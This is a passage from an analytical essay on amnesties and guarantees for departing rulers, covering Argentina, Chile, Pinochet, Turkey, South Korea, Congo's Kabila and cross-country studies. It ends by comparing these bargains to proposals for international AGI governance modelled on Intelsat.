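The lone dissenter, Carlos Fayt, thought the majority was applying international rules retroactively to acts committed in the 1970s. Judges in Spain and Uruguay found that objection persuasive. The Argentine majority answered that international law had already condemned these crimes when the officers committed them. That is a reasonable answer for torture and murder, which no officer can have thought lawful, but it doesn't fully address the officers' reliance on an immunity the Supreme Court itself had approved.

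By 2005, when Argentina's Supreme Court struck down the amnesty laws, the army could do little to stop prosecutions. Its last revolt had failed in December 1990, a few weeks before Menem pardoned the commanders. *Supreme Court declares amnesty laws unconstitutional*, a 2005 Newsday report, cited human rights groups as saying that courts could call about 3,000 officers for questioning, of whom about 300 were still serving.

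### Chile's unfinished kidnappings

Chile's 1978 amnesty decree covered crimes committed between the coup of September 1973 and 10 March 1978. The right and the appointed senators could keep Congress from repealing it, but they could not control how judges interpreted it. For two decades judges mostly closed the cases. They then ruled that if state agents had seized someone and never accounted for him, the kidnapping was legally still going on, so it had continued after March 1978 and fell outside the amnesty.

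Chile's Supreme Court accepted this reasoning in 1999, in a case against officers who had toured the provinces in 1973 and had prisoners killed. In 2003 a judge convicted Manuel Contreras, the former head of Pinochet's secret police, of kidnapping Miguel Ángel Sandoval, a tailor who had disappeared in 1975. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 2004. Argentina's judges applied the same idea to limitation periods. According to EHRAC's summary of the 2005 ruling, the limitation period for a disappearance does not run out while the victim's whereabouts remain unknown.

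The reasoning was ingenious but awkward, because nobody seriously believed that the victims were alive. It also favoured officers whose victims' bodies had been found, because those killings were complete before the amnesty's end date. In principle, an officer could escape a kidnapping charge by proving that he had murdered his prisoner. From 2006, the Supreme Court removed this anomaly by holding that no amnesty could cover crimes against humanity, after the Inter-American Court had ruled against Chile on the same point.

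### Pinochet in London

British police arrested Pinochet at a London clinic on 16 October 1998, at the request of the Spanish judge Baltasar Garzón. Pinochet had taken his lifetime seat in the Senate seven months earlier. The seat protected him from Chilean courts, and the 1978 amnesty decree protected his officers, but neither had any force in Britain.

In Britain, Augusto Pinochet claimed a protection separate from his guarantees in Chile, the immunity of former heads of state for their official acts. In March 1999 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected that claim by six votes to one, but only for torture committed after December 1988, when Britain's ratification of the UN Convention against Torture took effect. The ruling therefore covered only the last fifteen months of his more than sixteen years in power. The British government sent him home in March 2000, judging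 him too ill to stand trial. He died in 2006 before a court in any country had reached a verdict.

The Chilean army could threaten its own government but not a British court. Chile's elected government, which had to deal with the army, asked for Pinochet's return and argued that Chileans should judge him. That argument probably made it harder for Chile's judges to do nothing once he was back, and they stripped him of his immunity five months later.

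Krcmaric notes that, by custom, foreign courts can charge only former heads of state, whereas international courts can charge sitting ones too. A president responsible for killings therefore loses his protection from foreign judges like Garzón when he leaves office.

### Repeal in Turkey and a special law in South Korea

General Kenan Evren led Turkey's coup of September 1980. Two years later voters approved a constitution that barred any legal claim against the junta's members and made Evren president until 1989. On 12 September 2010, the thirtieth anniversary of the coup, 58 per cent of voters approved a package of amendments that included the repeal of this immunity.

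Evren's lawyers argued that the limitation period had long expired, but the court decided that the period could not have run while the constitution forbade prosecution. The trial opened in April 2012, when Evren was 94, and in June 2014 the court sentenced him and the other surviving junta member, Tahsin Şahinkaya, to life imprisonment. Both men died in 2015 with their appeals pending, so the convictions never became final.

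South Korea's former presidents Chun Doo-hwan and Roh Tae Woo had no amnesty. Chun was protected after he left office in 1988 because his successor was Roh, his military academy classmate and partner in the 1979 coup. Roh then merged his party with that of his old opponent Kim Young-sam, who won the presidency in 1992 as the merged party's candidate. Kim at first said that history should judge the coup. In July 1995 prosecutors declined to charge anyone over the army's killing of protesters in Gwangju in 1980, reasoning that a successful coup could not be punished.

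That October an opposition legislator exposed a huge secret fund that Roh had kept from his time as president. Amid public anger, Kim reversed himself, and in December the National Assembly passed a special act on the coup and the killings. The fifteen-year limitation period for the coup had expired, so the act did not count the years up to February 1993, during which the accused had controlled the prosecutors. Five of the nine Constitutional Court judges thought this at least partly unconstitutional, but striking the act down required six votes. In August 1996 a court sentenced Chun to death and Roh to more than 22 years in prison. An appeal court reduced the sentences, and Kim pardoned both men in December 1997, after they had served about two years.

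### How long each protection lasted

| Where | Protection | First trial or arrest | Interval | The old rulers' power to retaliate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Laws of 1986 and 1987 | Trial, 2006 | About 19 years | Last revolt failed in 1990 |
| Chile | Decree of 1978 | Conviction, 2003 | 25 years | Pinochet gave up the army command in 1998 |
| Britain | The same decree | Arrest, 1998 | 20 years | None over British courts |
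| Turkey | Constitution of 1982 | Trial, 2012 | 29 years | Government had defied an army warning in 2007 |
| South Korea | Friendly successor, 1988 | Trial, 1996 | 8 years | President had dismissed their network of officers from 1993 |

Except in Argentina, every domestic trial came after the old rulers had lost most of their power to retaliate. South Korea's came soonest, and Kim had made it easier, intentionally or not, by removing the members of Hanahoe, a secret officers' club that Chun had helped found. Argentina shows the risk of prosecuting earlier. Its prosecutors pursued serving officers in 1986 and 1987, while those officers could still mutiny, and Congress responded with the two immunity laws.

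Weakness alone did not bring about the trials, however. About sixteen years passed between the Argentine army's last revolt and the first trial under the annulled laws. As in Spain, the written protections stayed effective after the army was no longer a threat. South Korea's generals had no written protections, and they were jailed less than three years after losing their network.

Like Uruguay's officers, Evren benefited from delay, with more than twenty peaceful years between leaving the presidency and his trial. The trial did not prove that the army was harmless. Part of it attempted a coup in 2016, though those officers belonged to another generation and were not fighting to protect him.

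### What Joseph Kabila was promised

Joseph Kabila, president of the Democratic Republic of Congo from 2001 to 2019, had two kinds of protection, one published and one secret. The published one was the République démocratique du Congo's *Loi du 26 juillet 2018 portant statut des anciens présidents* (2018), which parliament passed five months before the election to replace him. Its preamble attributes the country's repeated crises and rebellions to former office-holders' insecurity. Article 7 gives a former elected president immunity for official acts. For other acts, article 8 allows prosecution only if two-thirds of the members of both chambers, sitting together, vote for it. The law also promised him a pension, bodyguards and five vehicles. The constitution made him a senator for life, with a senator's immunity.

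These terms were weaker than they looked. *Le statut penal des anciens presidents de la Republique elus* (2025) points out that the constitution does not address whether former presidents can face trial. Only the statute does, and parliament can change it.

The secret guarantee to Joseph Kabila, the outgoing president of the Democratic Republic of Congo, concerned political power. In January 2019 the country's electoral commission declared Félix Tshisekedi, an opposition leader, the winner of the presidential election. Leaked results from the Catholic Church's observers indicated that another opposition candidate, Martin Fayulu, had won. Tshisekedi then governed in coalition with Kabila's camp, which kept control of parliament. Many Congolese concluded that Kabila had chosen Tshisekedi as a successor he could make a deal with.

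The Kabila and Tshisekedi camps governed together in public for almost two years, so their coalition is beyond dispute, but the evidence that they signed an agreement is much weaker. According to KT Press's *Joseph Kabila Keeps Sole Copy of Power Agreement with Félix Tshisekedi* (2026), Kabila told the Belgian newspaper *La Libre Belgique* in March 2026 that he and Tshisekedi had signed a single sheet of paper at his farm on 8 January 2019, two days before the electoral commission announced the election result. He said he had kept the only copy because the other side would have put it on social media. Corneille Nangaa, who headed the commission, has said since 2023 that he helped draft the deal.

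Both witnesses now have reasons to embarrass Tshisekedi. Nangaa was already in exile and denouncing him in 2023, and is now one of Kabila's deputies in a rebel movement. Tshisekedi insists that he won legitimately, and his spokesman dismissed the matter as "ancient history". KT Press also reports that the terms left Kabila's camp in control of the army, the intelligence services and much of the state economy, with the presidents of Kenya, South Africa and Egypt as guarantors. But KT Press is a Rwandan outlet, and Rwanda backs the rebels Kabila has joined. The two camps probably reached some understanding before the announcement, given how they behaved afterwards. Its exact terms are unproven, and neither Nangaa's account nor KT Press's includes a promise that Kabila would not be prosecuted.

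### How Kabila's protections failed

Tshisekedi ended the coalition in December 2020 by persuading enough of Kabila's legislators to change sides. Kabila's share depended on the loyalty of politicians, whom a president with jobs to hand out could win over, whereas Fearon and Francois assume that a government cannot take back the old rulers' share without a fight. Kabila left for South Africa in 2023.

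M23, a Rwandan-backed armed movement, had been taking territory in the east. In February 2025, as it advanced on Bukavu, Tshisekedi publicly accused Kabila of sponsoring it. The justice minister asked for a prosecution in April, the Senate lifted Kabila's immunity in May, and the trial opened in July. On 30 September a military court sentenced him to death for treason, war crimes and other offences, and ordered him to pay about $50 billion in damages. Reuters' *Congo's ex-president Kabila sentenced to death in absentia by military court* (2025) notes that he had no lawyer at the trial.

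The charges against Kabila concerned his alleged role in the rebellion, long after he had left office, so the immunity for official acts in article 7 did not apply. Article 8 apparently did apply, and it requires a vote of both chambers. The Senate voted alone and lifted only his immunity as a senator. The government can answer that the guarantees never gave Kabila the right to start a war. If he was already backing M23, he broke the bargain himself, as Ali Abdullah Saleh did in Yemen. At the time, Kabila denied backing the group.

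*The return of Joseph Kabila* (Titeca, Muhoza and Mukena, 2026) records that on 12 October 2026, in the rebel-held city of Goma, Kabila announced that M23 and its political allies were joining a new movement that he leads, the Front for the Refoundation of the Nation. By then he had been sentenced to death, the state had seized his assets and his party was suspended. An analyst quoted in Kahawatungu's *Suited and booted*, a reprint of a BBC feature, thought he had been "left with no other choice". According to Africa Intelligence's *Inside Joseph Kabila and Félix Tshisekedi's failed mediation* (2026), he had first sent an envoy to Kinshasa for talks, which centred on the death sentence. The sequence is consistent with the verdict having been right, as his opponents can say, and also with the trial having helped to make him a rebel leader.

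Tshisekedi had taken away Kabila's majority in parliament, but an army outside Tshisekedi's control and backed by a foreign state was able to give Kabila a new means of retaliation. This distinguishes Kabila's case from the five others and matters for any government considering a trial. Agence Afrique (2026) reported that on 1 December 2026 he said he favoured the peace process and had ordered his forces to defend the territory they held.

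### Whether trials keep other rulers in office

Tshisekedi will depend on the 2018 law for protection if he leaves on time. His second and last term ends in 2028, and Africanews' *DRC's former leader Kabila is Rwandan 'proxy,' Tshisekedi tells lawmakers* (2026) describes opposition rallies against a constitutional amendment that could allow him a third. He has shown how easily a government can bypass the law, which gives him a reason to stay. Ambition would explain the amendment just as well, so this case alone cannot show whether broken guarantees make rulers try to stay in office.

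The political scientist Kathryn Sikkink has made the best-known case for trials. Kim and Sikkink (2009), in *Explaining the Deterrence Effect of Human Rights Prosecutions for Transitional Countries*, compared countries that had recently left authoritarian rule or civil war. Those that prosecuted officials for abuses became less repressive than those that did not, and trials in one country also seemed to reduce repression in its neighbours. Truth commissions offered a useful comparison because they condemn abuses without punishing anyone. Kim and Sikkink concluded that repression fell partly because of the prospect of punishment and partly because ideas about what officials may do were changing.

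One weakness of this evidence is that governments tend to prosecute when the old army is already weak, as the intervals above suggest, and a weak army may commit fewer abuses whether or not anyone goes to jail. Statistical controls can reduce this problem but probably not remove it. Krcmaric also notes that the sample includes only countries where the old rulers had already left power or were leaving, so it cannot show how a trial affects a dictator in a neighboring country who is still deciding whether to leave.

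Escribà-Folch and Wright (2011) studied those dictators using Kim and Sikkink's data on trials. They reasoned that a trial abroad should frighten a ruler only if he has little else to protect him after he leaves office, which is most true of personalist dictators. In their later published study, personalist dictatorships were less likely to democratise when neighbouring countries prosecuted former officials. They found no such effect on other dictatorships.

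This considerably limits the harm that trials do, but the harm is still not small. Personal dictators are also the rulers most likely to end in collapse or overthrow, so keeping them in office longer may lead to a worse ending. Another comment on The Monkey Cage (2011), the political science blog where Escribà-Folch and Wright set out their argument, makes a related point about human rights treaties. A dictator who accepts that he could face trial if he falls signals to his opponents that he will resist removal, which may discourage them from trying to remove him. Repression could increase or decrease as a result, but he should stay in office longer.

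The two sets of findings are compatible, because trials may restrain officials in countries that have already changed regime while making a few dictators elsewhere harder to remove. It is unknown how the gains compare with the losses. *Behind Bars and Bargains* (Dancy, Marchesi and colleagues 2019), which Sikkink co-wrote, still described the evidence on trials and amnesties as mixed.

Neither study separates trials that broke a promise from trials of people who had never received one. The difference ought to matter, because rulers who see a democracy prosecute a defeated junta learn that defeat is dangerous and may bargain harder for an amnesty, while those who see it prosecute a leader who left under an amnesty learn that the amnesty may be worthless. Argentina's trials of the 1980s were of the first kind, and their effect on Chile's officers fits Escribà-Folch and Wright's finding about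 regimes with institutions to fall back on. In October 1989 Pinochet warned that the rule of law would be over if anyone touched one of his men, but he still handed over the presidency five months later and kept command of the army.

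## What the cross-country data show

The broadest evidence on how often guarantees protect departing rulers comes from Albertus and Menaldo, whose 2014 article covers 113 transitions to democracy between 1875 and 2004. For each transition, they recorded whether the new democracy began under a holdover constitution and what happened to the last ruler before democracy. They count exile, imprisonment and violent death as punishment. They compare countries that kept a holdover constitution with those that wrote a new one or revived one from an earlier democratic period.

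### How rulers fared

Of the 113 democracies, 54 began under a holdover constitution. Five of their departing rulers (about 9 per cent) suffered punishment, compared with 14 (about 24 per cent) in the other 59. Albertus and Menaldo report the rates as 4 and 12 per cent because they calculate them as shares of all 113 transitions.

They then used a probit regression, which relates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome to other variables. Without controls, the estimated probability of punishment was 15 percentage points lower under a holdover constitution, about the same as the gap between the two rates. The difference remained statistically significant after they controlled for how the ruler had taken power, his age and time in office, and the country's income, growth, population and civil wars. When they controlled for the ruler's record in international crises and wars, the difference grew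 to 19 points. The results were similar for a larger group of 145 rulers, which included everyone who had held office in the year before a transition.

Albertus and Menaldo counted punishment only if it came within a year of the ruler's leaving office, because later punishment might be for something he had done since. They therefore list Pinochet, Chun Doo-hwan and Kenan Evren as safe, although each later faced arrest or trial. All three left under constitutions carried over from their own regimes. Gregorio Álvarez of Uruguay did not, but he is also listed as safe. The figures thus measure protection only during the first year, when the old army is usually still strong.

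Exile counts as punishment even if the ruler bargained for it, so a successful exile deal looks like a failure. On the article's list, eight of the nineteen punished rulers went into exile, including Marcos and Paraguay's Alfredo Stroessner. It also includes Panama's Manuel Noriega, whom American troops captured, and Michael Collins, who died in the Irish civil war. A constitution could hardly have protected either man. With only nineteen cases, a few like these can change the result noticeably.

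In their 2018 book, Albertus and Menaldo also looked at how long rulers lived after leaving office, which avoids the one-year limit. Their estimate is 0.51 on a logarithmic scale, which means that rulers who left under holdover constitutions lived roughly two-thirds longer, not 5.1 per cent longer as they say. The comparison covers only 76 rulers and leaves out everyone still alive in 2016.

### South Africa is not in the sample

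South Africa's 1994 transition is the best-known case of temporary power-sharing. The article and the book both use it to illustrate how outgoing elites protect themselves, but neither includes it in the data behind its estimates. This is probably because their definition of democracy requires power to have changed hands between parties, and the ANC has won every national election since 1994.

Zimbabwe's 1980 transition is missing too. Colombia's National Front is included as a holdover case, but the data don't record that its central provisions had an end date. The book's list of constitutional features covers federalism, electoral systems, bans on left-wing parties, property rights and protection from later punishment, but not sunset clauses. The statistics can therefore suggest whether an inherited constitution helps a ruler, but not whether a temporary guarantee works as well as a permanent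 one.

### A change in the coding

Estimates of the share of democratic transitions with holdover constitutions range from just under half to 70 per cent, depending on the study and its method. Using Albertus and Menaldo's 2014 data, Fearon and Francois count 39 among the 80 transitions since 1945. An earlier version of their work, *Elite-Initiated Democratization*, combined the same constitutional data with another list of regimes and found 37 in 77 transitions between 1946 and 2004. Albertus and Menaldo's 2018 book reports higher shares, 70 per cent of transitions since 1950 and 80 of 122 since 1800.

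Much of the increase comes from moving Romania, Panama, Poland and Spain into the holdover group. Romania replaced its communist constitution in 1991, about a year after the transition, and that constitution was not designed to protect Nicolae Ceaușescu after he left power. The new classification seems to group old constitutions that remained in force for a while with Chile's, which Pinochet's government designed to last.

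The book's classification affects the comparison of rulers' fates. Under it, six of the fourteen punished rulers whom the article lists as having no holdover constitution did have one. They are Ceaușescu, Noriega, Yahya Khan of Pakistan, Teodoro Picado of Costa Rica, Arturo Alessandri of Chile and Bob Denard, a French mercenary who controlled the Comoros.

| | 2014 classification | 2018 classification |
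|---|---|---|
| Punished, with a holdover constitution | 5 of 54 (9%) | 11 of about 74 (15%) |
| Punished, without one | 14 of 59 (24%) | 8 of about 39 (21%) |
| Difference | About 15 points | About 6 points |

Chance could easily produce a six-point difference in groups this small. The book still reports that, with control variables included, a democracy with a holdover constitution was 25 per cent less likely to punish its last dictator. Unlike the 2014 result, which was visible in the raw figures, the 2018 result depends on having chosen the right controls.

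### Strong elites get both

Even the larger gap would not show that constitutions protect rulers, because a ruler whose army and allies remain strong can impose a constitution on his successors, and the same strength may stop them from arresting him.

Suppose that 100 strong rulers and 100 weak ones leave office, and that 5 per cent of the strong and 30 per cent of the weak are then punished, whatever constitution they leave behind. If 80 of the strong rulers and 20 of the weak ones obtain holdover constitutions, 10 per cent of rulers with these constitutions are punished, compared with 25 per cent of those without them. These rates are almost the same as the 9 and 24 per cent in the 2014 article, even though constitutions have no effect in this example.

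Albertus and Menaldo controlled for some signs of strength, such as whether the regime was military, single-party or personal. They found that personal dictators were more likely than other rulers to be punished, and that the effect of the constitution remained. But a variable for military rule has the same value for Argentina's and Chile's regimes, which left office in very different conditions.

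### What the instruments assume

Albertus and Menaldo tried to get around this problem with instrumental variables. The method looks for something that makes a holdover constitution more likely but has no other influence on the ruler's fate. Comparing countries by that factor should then show the effect of the constitution itself. They used two such factors:

- *The age of the state* measures how long a country has had an organised government, with less weight on distant centuries. Older states should be better at collecting taxes, controlling their territory and managing the adoption of a constitution.
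- *An effective legislature under the dictatorship* is one with some power over the executive. A ruler who already has a working legislature should find it easier to organise a constituent assembly and control the result.

Both factors predicted holdover constitutions. Moving from the lowest to the highest value of the first factor raised the probability of a holdover constitution by 65 percentage points, and having an effective legislature raised it by 21. Rulers in countries where these factors made a holdover constitution more likely suffered less punishment.

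This is the effect of constitutions only if state age and legislatures do not protect rulers in any other way, which is hard to believe. An old state may have judges who are reluctant to jail a former head of state, or an army disciplined enough to defend him. A legislature that could restrain a dictator may also have prevented some of the crimes he could later be prosecuted for.

Albertus and Menaldo reply with a statistical test, which gave no sign that either factor was invalid. But the test compares the results from the two factors, so it can miss a problem that biases both in the same direction. They also point to weak leaders who left safely under holdover constitutions, such as Hungary's Mátyás Szűrös. Szűrös, however, was a caretaker who held office for 197 days, so he had done little that a new government would want to punish. The article's examples of strong rulers who left without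 a constitution include Guatemala's Carlos Castillo Armas, whom the book later moved to the holdover group.

The size of the estimates is another reason for caution. When Albertus and Menaldo limited the sample to rulers who had lasted more than a year, they estimated that a holdover constitution lowered the probability of punishment by between 123 and 144 percentage points, although a probability cannot fall by more than 100 points. The direction of the effect may still be right, but the estimates are little help in judging how much protection a constitution provides.

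### Rulers who never enter the data

All the rulers in these comparisons had already lost power to a democracy. However, in the 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 that Geddes, Wright and Frantz cover in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy. In the rest, the regime continued under a new leader or another dictatorship took over.

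Albertus and Menaldo's sample excludes dictators who expect prison and stay in office until they die. This could bias their results in the opposite direction from the bias caused by elite strength. If guarantees persuade the rulers who most fear punishment to step down, the group with holdover constitutions will contain more people whom a new government wants to punish, and those constitutions will look less protective than they are. Nobody knows which bias is larger.

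Dictators seem safer losing power to a democracy than to another dictator. Geddes and her colleagues found preliminary evidence that rulers were more likely to be punished if a new autocracy replaced their regime than if a democracy did. Tanaka (2016), in *Retirement Planning for Dictators*, cites an estimate that 47 per cent of dictators who lost power between 1946 and 2004 suffered exile, imprisonment or death. The figure was 17 per cent in Albertus and Menaldo's main sample of rulers whose countries democratised. The two studies cover different periods and count somewhat differently, so the comparison is rough.

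Tanaka's own study examines autocrats' decisions to hold elections. It covers 1960 to 2004, when autocrats held 136 competitive elections. An election counts as competitive if opposition is allowed, more than one party is legal and voters can choose between candidates, even if the vote is unfair. Tanaka argues that a ruler who holds one gains legitimacy, which makes him awkward to punish, and may also get an explicit promise such as immunity or a new post.

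Autocrats who hold elections may differ in other ways from those who do not, so Tanaka used entropy balancing, which reweights the comparison group so that the two groups match on average in their recorded characteristics. After this adjustment, autocrats who had held competitive elections were still more likely to leave peacefully, whatever kind of regime they led.

Matching similar rulers gives better evidence than a simple comparison, but it can only use recorded characteristics. The data don't include a dictator's private confidence in his generals, which could affect the result either way, since a confident ruler may risk an election or, as Tanaka points out, may see no need for one. The finding also does not show that written guarantees matter, because holding the election may have been enough. Zambia's Kenneth Kaunda, one of Tanaka's examples, lost the election he introduced in 1991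 and was neither executed nor exiled.

### What the public pays

Many democracies are very unequal, although democracy should reduce inequality if poorer voters can tax the rich. Using data from countries around the world between 1972 and 2008, Albertus and Menaldo (2013) found that democracy was associated with more redistribution only if the elite was politically weak during the transition, for example because it faced revolutionary pressure. Redistribution was also greater where the new democracy wrote its own constitution. The result was the same for three measures of redistribution.

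The 2018 book compares each country with itself over time, which controls for permanent differences between countries, such as their history of plantation farming. Taxes became more regressive under an elite-biased democracy than under dictatorship, and the exchange rate tended to be more rigid. Once Albertus and Menaldo controlled for the type of the old regime, however, the differences from dictatorship mostly became statistically insignificant. They infer that the old elite got roughly as good a deal as before, but the evidence for this is weaker than they suggest, because the data may simply be too noisy to detect a difference.

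The selection problem also affects these findings. A landowning class strong enough to shape the constitution can also fund parties, own newspapers and threaten to move its money abroad, which would limit redistribution under any constitution. Comparing the same country before and after its transition does not help much, because the elite's strength may change at the transition too. The findings are good evidence that transitions led by strong elites bring less redistribution, but weaker evidence that constitutional clauses are the reason.

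### How long the constitutions lasted

Democracies eventually replaced 26 of the 80 holdover constitutions in the book and made major amendments to another 12 that reduced the elite's advantages. Another 36 were never amended under democracy. Albertus and Menaldo conclude that these constitutions rarely change in ways that hurt the old elite, and that when they do, the changes usually come years or decades later, often after the former dictator and his closest allies have died.

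Their own list suggests a different pattern for outright replacement. Twenty-one of the 26 replacements came within five years of the transition, including Spain's after one year and Brazil's after three. The other five took from ten years (Uruguay) to 63 (Sweden). A holdover constitution seems most likely to be replaced in the first few years after the transition. Some early replacements were probably part of the transition plan, since a country may hold its first election under the old rules to choose the people who will write new ones.

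Even when a constitution was never amended, the guarantee did not always last. Argentina's transitions of 1958, 1963 and 1973 are all among the never-amended cases, but each of those democracies collapsed before there was much time to change the rules. Burundi's democracy of 1993 also broke down quickly. Such cases do not show that the old elite secured a durable bargain.

### Which kinds of power-sharing go with lasting democracy

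In *Safeguarding Democracy*, Graham, Miller and Strøm (2017) used data from 1975 to 2015 to test whether power-sharing helps democracies survive. They distinguished three kinds of power-sharing. Inclusive arrangements reserve a place in government for particular groups, for example through ethnic quotas. Dispersive arrangements, such as federalism, divide power among territories. Constraining arrangements limit what anyone in office can do, through independent courts, civilian control of the army and protection of rights.

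Inclusive power-sharing was associated with longer-lived democracy only in countries recovering from civil conflict. In those countries, dispersive power-sharing was associated with shorter-lived democracy. Only constraining power-sharing was consistently associated with longer-lived democracy. South Africa's guaranteed cabinet seats were a form of inclusive power-sharing, which arguably could help there because of the country's then-recent political violence.

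These results offer little support for the guarantees that armies usually demand. Graham and his colleagues treat civilian control of the armed forces as a protection for democracy, whereas departing officers typically ask to be exempt from it. The study does not show that refusing these demands would have been better, because a country that refuses them may never become a democracy and would then be left out of the comparison. Independent courts are also easier to establish where the old rulers are already weak.

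### Amnesties combined with trials

Olsen, Payne and Reiter (2010), in *The Justice Balance*, compared countries that used trials, amnesties and truth commissions after a transition. Human rights and democracy improved where countries combined trials with amnesties, with or without a truth commission. Truth commissions on their own were associated with worse results. They argue that trials hold some people accountable while amnesties keep the rest from threatening the new government.

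The finding fits a policy of trying a few leaders and sparing their subordinates, but countries can end up with both trials and immunity laws in other ways. In Uruguay and Argentina, the later trials came about two decades after the immunity laws. Democracy had time to grow stronger in between, so the trials may have been a result of that improvement as well as a cause. Distinguishing cause from result would require data on the order of the measures and on the army's strength at each step.

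## Guarantees for leading AI developers and states

Several proposals would have the countries and companies that lead in artificial intelligence (AI) accept limits on what they build, though they are not about to lose office. Like undefeated rulers, they can refuse, so anyone who wants their consent may have to offer something in return. Most of the proposals concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work at least as well as people, or superintelligence, which would be far more capable.

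### What the proposals offer

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the strictest limits. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that supports such limits because it considers catastrophe the most likely result of building superintelligence with present methods (*Summary*, 2026). A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the scale of AI training and stop dangerous research, while people kept access to today's safe applications. The main benefit to a leading developer or state, apart from safety, would be that its rivals had to stop too.

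Under the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough could produce them. This would protect everyone else from the leading developer.

Forethought, a research organisation, has done more on what a leading state might be offered. Its *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recommends studying the body that ran the first global satellite network, but leaves voting shares, the division of benefits and enforcement to later work. A draft treaty followed in 2026, but its writer shared it as work in progress and expected many of the details to be wrong. The comparisons with departing rulers below are inferences that go beyond Forethought's argument, which draws on satellites rather than democratic transitions.

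### Intelsat's interim terms

In the early 1960s the United States was behind the Soviet Union in the space race but well ahead in communications satellites. Congress created a private company, COMSAT, in 1962 to build a global system with other countries. COMSAT had the means to start alone. It raised $200 million from investors and had ordered its first satellite before any other government signed an agreement. But the American government wanted to win over developing countries, and it needed foreign consent because every link requires a ground station in the other country.

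AT&T, the telephone company, was the leading private developer and had planned its own satellite system. The government feared a monopoly that would serve mainly rich countries, and chose COMSAT instead. Congress gave telephone and telegraph carriers half of COMSAT's shares and six of its fifteen directors. This is the closest thing in the case to a guarantee for a company, though Forethought doesn't describe it as compensation.

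The governments signed an interim agreement in August 1964. It gave COMSAT 61.0 per cent of the votes, the European members together 30.5 per cent, and Canada, Australia and Japan together 8.5 per cent (*Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, UK Treaty Series, 1966).

The governing committee was to seek unanimity and otherwise decide by majority. The United States held a majority by itself, so the other members could never outvote it. On fourteen subjects, including the type of satellite, the budget and large contracts, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's own by at least 12.5 points. Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5 points, so even with their support the United States needed at least 4 more from Europe. If sixty days passed without agreement on certain urgent matters, the required margin fell to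 8.5 points, and the United States could then win with the support of those three countries alone.

New members could not take away the United States' majority either. Their combined share could not exceed 17 per cent, and everyone else's votes shrank in proportion, which left the United States with at least 50.6 per cent. Forethought gives the US starting share as 60.1 per cent, but the same dilution would have reduced that to 49.9 per cent, less than a majority, so the treaty's figure is more likely to be right.

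In return, the United States promised to negotiate permanent terms later. The committee had to report on them by January 1969, and governments were to aim for a new agreement by January 1970. But the interim agreement stayed in force until its replacement took effect, so delay favoured the United States. According to Forethought, everybody expected the American lead to shrink, and American negotiators wanted the interim terms to last as long as possible. The replacement took effect in February 1973, three years after the target date.

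| | Interim terms, 1964 | Permanent terms, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American votes | 61.0%, with a floor of about 50.6% | Based on use, with a ceiling of 40% |
| Manager | COMSAT | Intelsat itself, after a transition to 1979 |
| Separate satellite systems | Not allowed | Possible through a set procedure |
| Assembly of governments | None | One vote each, with two-thirds needed on matters of substance |

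The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971) set each member's investment share by how much it used the system, so the American share could fall as other countries made more calls. By 1996 COMSAT, the US signatory, held 19 per cent and was still the largest owner in an organisation of 139 countries, according to *Competitive Impact of Restructuring the International Satellite Organizations* (1996) by GAO, Congress's audit office.

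The United States gave up its majority in Intelsat, but the 1964 agreement required any permanent terms to protect members' investments. Washington also kept power outside the organisation. In the late 1990s Congress considered a bill to restrict Intelsat's access to the American market until it privatised. A Senate report on the bill argued that an intergovernmental structure should no longer favour one competitor. Intelsat privatised in 2001, though Forethought attributes this mainly to competition and the end of the Cold War.

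### A draft treaty for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies the interim terms to AI. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries essential to making advanced chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Members would stop training the most powerful models outside the project unless the project approved. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that kept the rules, whether or not they joined, and later members and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages.

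Forethought wants the United States to have a majority of votes to make the plan feasible, since it thinks the most likely alternative is American domination without partners. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as choosing the company that builds the AI or releasing a model, would need two-thirds.

The strength of that check depends on whether unsold shares count towards the total, which the draft leaves open. Only countries may vote, and the last 23 per cent of shares would be unsold at first. If those shares don't count, the United States starts with 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, and can take major decisions alone. If they do, it needs another 14.7 points, nearly everything the other founders hold. Forethought's summary of the plan also requires the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, which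 would solve the problem, but the draft treaty omits that condition.

The draft also calls its terms interim, with permanent ones due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. It doesn't specify what happens if members miss that deadline. Amending the treaty is a major decision, so the United States could block a replacement. Lebanon's "transitional" shares of power have lasted for a century under similar conditions.

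Forethought worries that the United States might seize the whole project after AGI arrives, and proposes safeguards against this. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. If technically feasible, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, and nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

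These safeguards resemble the share an army keeps in Fearon and Francois's model, because the side that wants to change the arrangement has to seize something it does not hold. But splitting the weights protects only the finished model. American engineers would still know how to train another one, and half the project's computers would be in their country. The safeguards would probably delay a breakaway but not prevent it.

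### Who could take each offer back

| Offer | Recipient | Who could withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Extra votes | Leading state | The other members, unless the leader can veto amendments |
| Share of profits | States and companies that invest | The project's members, by changing the terms; governments, by taxing the profits |
| Contract to build the AI | Companies | The project's members |
| Chips and data centres | Member states and their companies | Governments where the factories and data centres are |
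| Protection from lawsuits | Companies | The legislature that granted it; foreign courts might never recognise it |

The draft treaty contains every offer in the table except protection from lawsuits. Intelsat's 1964 terms included a narrow form of this protection, under which members could not claim damages from each other if a satellite failed. A law that protected an AI company from lawsuits by its victims would be closer to an amnesty and would have the same weaknesses at home and abroad.

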